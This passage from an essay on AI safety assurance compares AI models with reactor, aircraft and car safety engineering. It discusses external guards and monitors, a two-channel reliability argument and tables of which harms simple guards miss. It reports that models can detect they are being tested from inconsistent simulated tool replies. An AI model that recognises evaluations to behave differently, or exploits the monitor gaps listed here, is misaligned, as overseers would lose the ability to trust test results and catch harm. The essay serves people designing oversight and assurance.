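These are advantages over hardware and human operators, but not over ordinary aircraft software, which engineers can also read and replay, and which has a design that explains what each part is for. Replaying an agent is also harder than replaying a single answer. If a changed activation leads the agent to open a different web page, the recording doesn't contain that page's response, so someone has to simulate it. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

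Outside verifiers usually lack the access that Seth and Sankarapu call for, so the inside of a model can be as hard for them to inspect as the inside of a sealed valve.

### How much understanding engineers need

Engineers don't need to understand every detail of a reactor's core while it is running, although people who demand interpretability often assume that engineers fully understand every system they approve. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a protection system relies on a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, much as a vet might monitor an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate. Engineers define a region in which the plant is safe, and the protection system acts when the plant leaves it.

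Engineers must understand a plant's protection system very well, including how its measurements relate to danger. This knowledge is easier to obtain because it covers only a small part of the plant. An AI developer might likewise be able to leave a model largely unexplained if a simple external guard could detect when the model was about to do harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby found little of this thinking in the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. Those frameworks mostly reduced risk by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

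Rushby proposes monitors that check an aircraft or car against written rules, such as the rules of the air or the highway code. He argues that checking what a vehicle does is much easier than controlling it. For example, a program that keeps a car in its lane has to find the lane, but its monitor only has to check that nothing is in the way.

Under the two-channel argument, a guard can also make a demanding target testable. Suppose a dangerous command may get through at most once in 10 million hours, and the guard has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being imperfect. If the model and the guard share no faults, the system meets this target even if the model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. Testers could check that rate with about 3,000 hours of testing in which the model issues no such command.

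Rushby thinks that such monitors would surely have prevented several fatal self-driving crashes, including one in which the car did not detect a truck crossing its path. He had not tested the idea, so this is too confident. The monitor would also have to detect the truck, and might miss it if it used the same camera as the driving system. Rushby acknowledges that the monitor needs a reliable view of the situation and that false alarms can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash.

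### Which harms a guard can recognise

A guard works best if a few measurements reveal the danger before the harm occurs. Some tasks meet this condition much better than others.

| Task for the AI | What a simple guard could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a reactor's ordinary controls | Temperature, pressure and flow | A fault in the sensors |
| Setting a drug dose on a pump | The maximum dose for this patient | A dose within the limit of the wrong drug |
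| Paying a company's invoices | The payee, each amount and the daily total | A false invoice from an approved supplier |
| Writing software | Which files and networks the AI can reach | A subtle vulnerability in the code |
| Answering chemistry questions | Words on a banned list | Dangerous advice in ordinary words |
| Advising people on politics | Very little | Persuasion that gradually misleads them |

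In the first two tasks, the harm depends mainly on physical quantities. The payment guard can't detect every fraud, but it can limit the loss to an amount a company can often tolerate. In the last two tasks, the harm depends on what the words mean and what people do with them. For example, the same explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student or a poisoner.

A developer could use a second language model to judge the meaning of the first model's answers, or a probe to read the first model's activations. Either guard might catch many harmful answers. But both are learned detectors, too complex to justify a high probability of perfection, so the developer would still have to solve the problem of assurance, now for the guard instead of the model.

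Simple guards could therefore provide most of the evidence for an AI that acts through a narrow channel and can be stopped safely, but only a small part of it for an AI that gives open-ended advice.

### Which differences would remain

Some of the differences call for more research, while restricted use would remove others without any advance in interpretability.

| Difference from engineering | More research or restricted use? | Where it would remain |
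|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Restricted use: give the model one job | Chatbots that the public can use for anything |
| Unknown surroundings | Restricted use: approve each application separately | Applications that nobody reviews |
| No physical limits on inputs | Restricted use: accept only fixed forms and commands | Free conversation |
| Frequent changes | Restricted use: freeze the model and its tools | Models with published weights |
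| No accident record | Research: release in stages and report incidents | Disasters too rare or too severe to learn from |
| Recognition of tests | Research: make tests realistic and measure the effect | Situations that testers cannot imitate |
| No agreed limit on harm | Restricted use: remove access to dangerous tools | Models that can do great harm through advice alone |

Restricting how a model is used is the more dependable remedy, but it removes much of what customers pay for. A company might accept that loss for a model that controls machinery but not for a general assistant.

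Research on evaluation awareness may have to be repeated for each new model. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so an assessor would have to check each time whether the test still resembled real use.

Better methods may not help at all with disagreements about how much harm is acceptable, because that is a political question. Also, aviation regulators can revise their requirements after a crash, but if the first failure of an AI system could be irreversible, AI regulators would need the right requirements beforehand.
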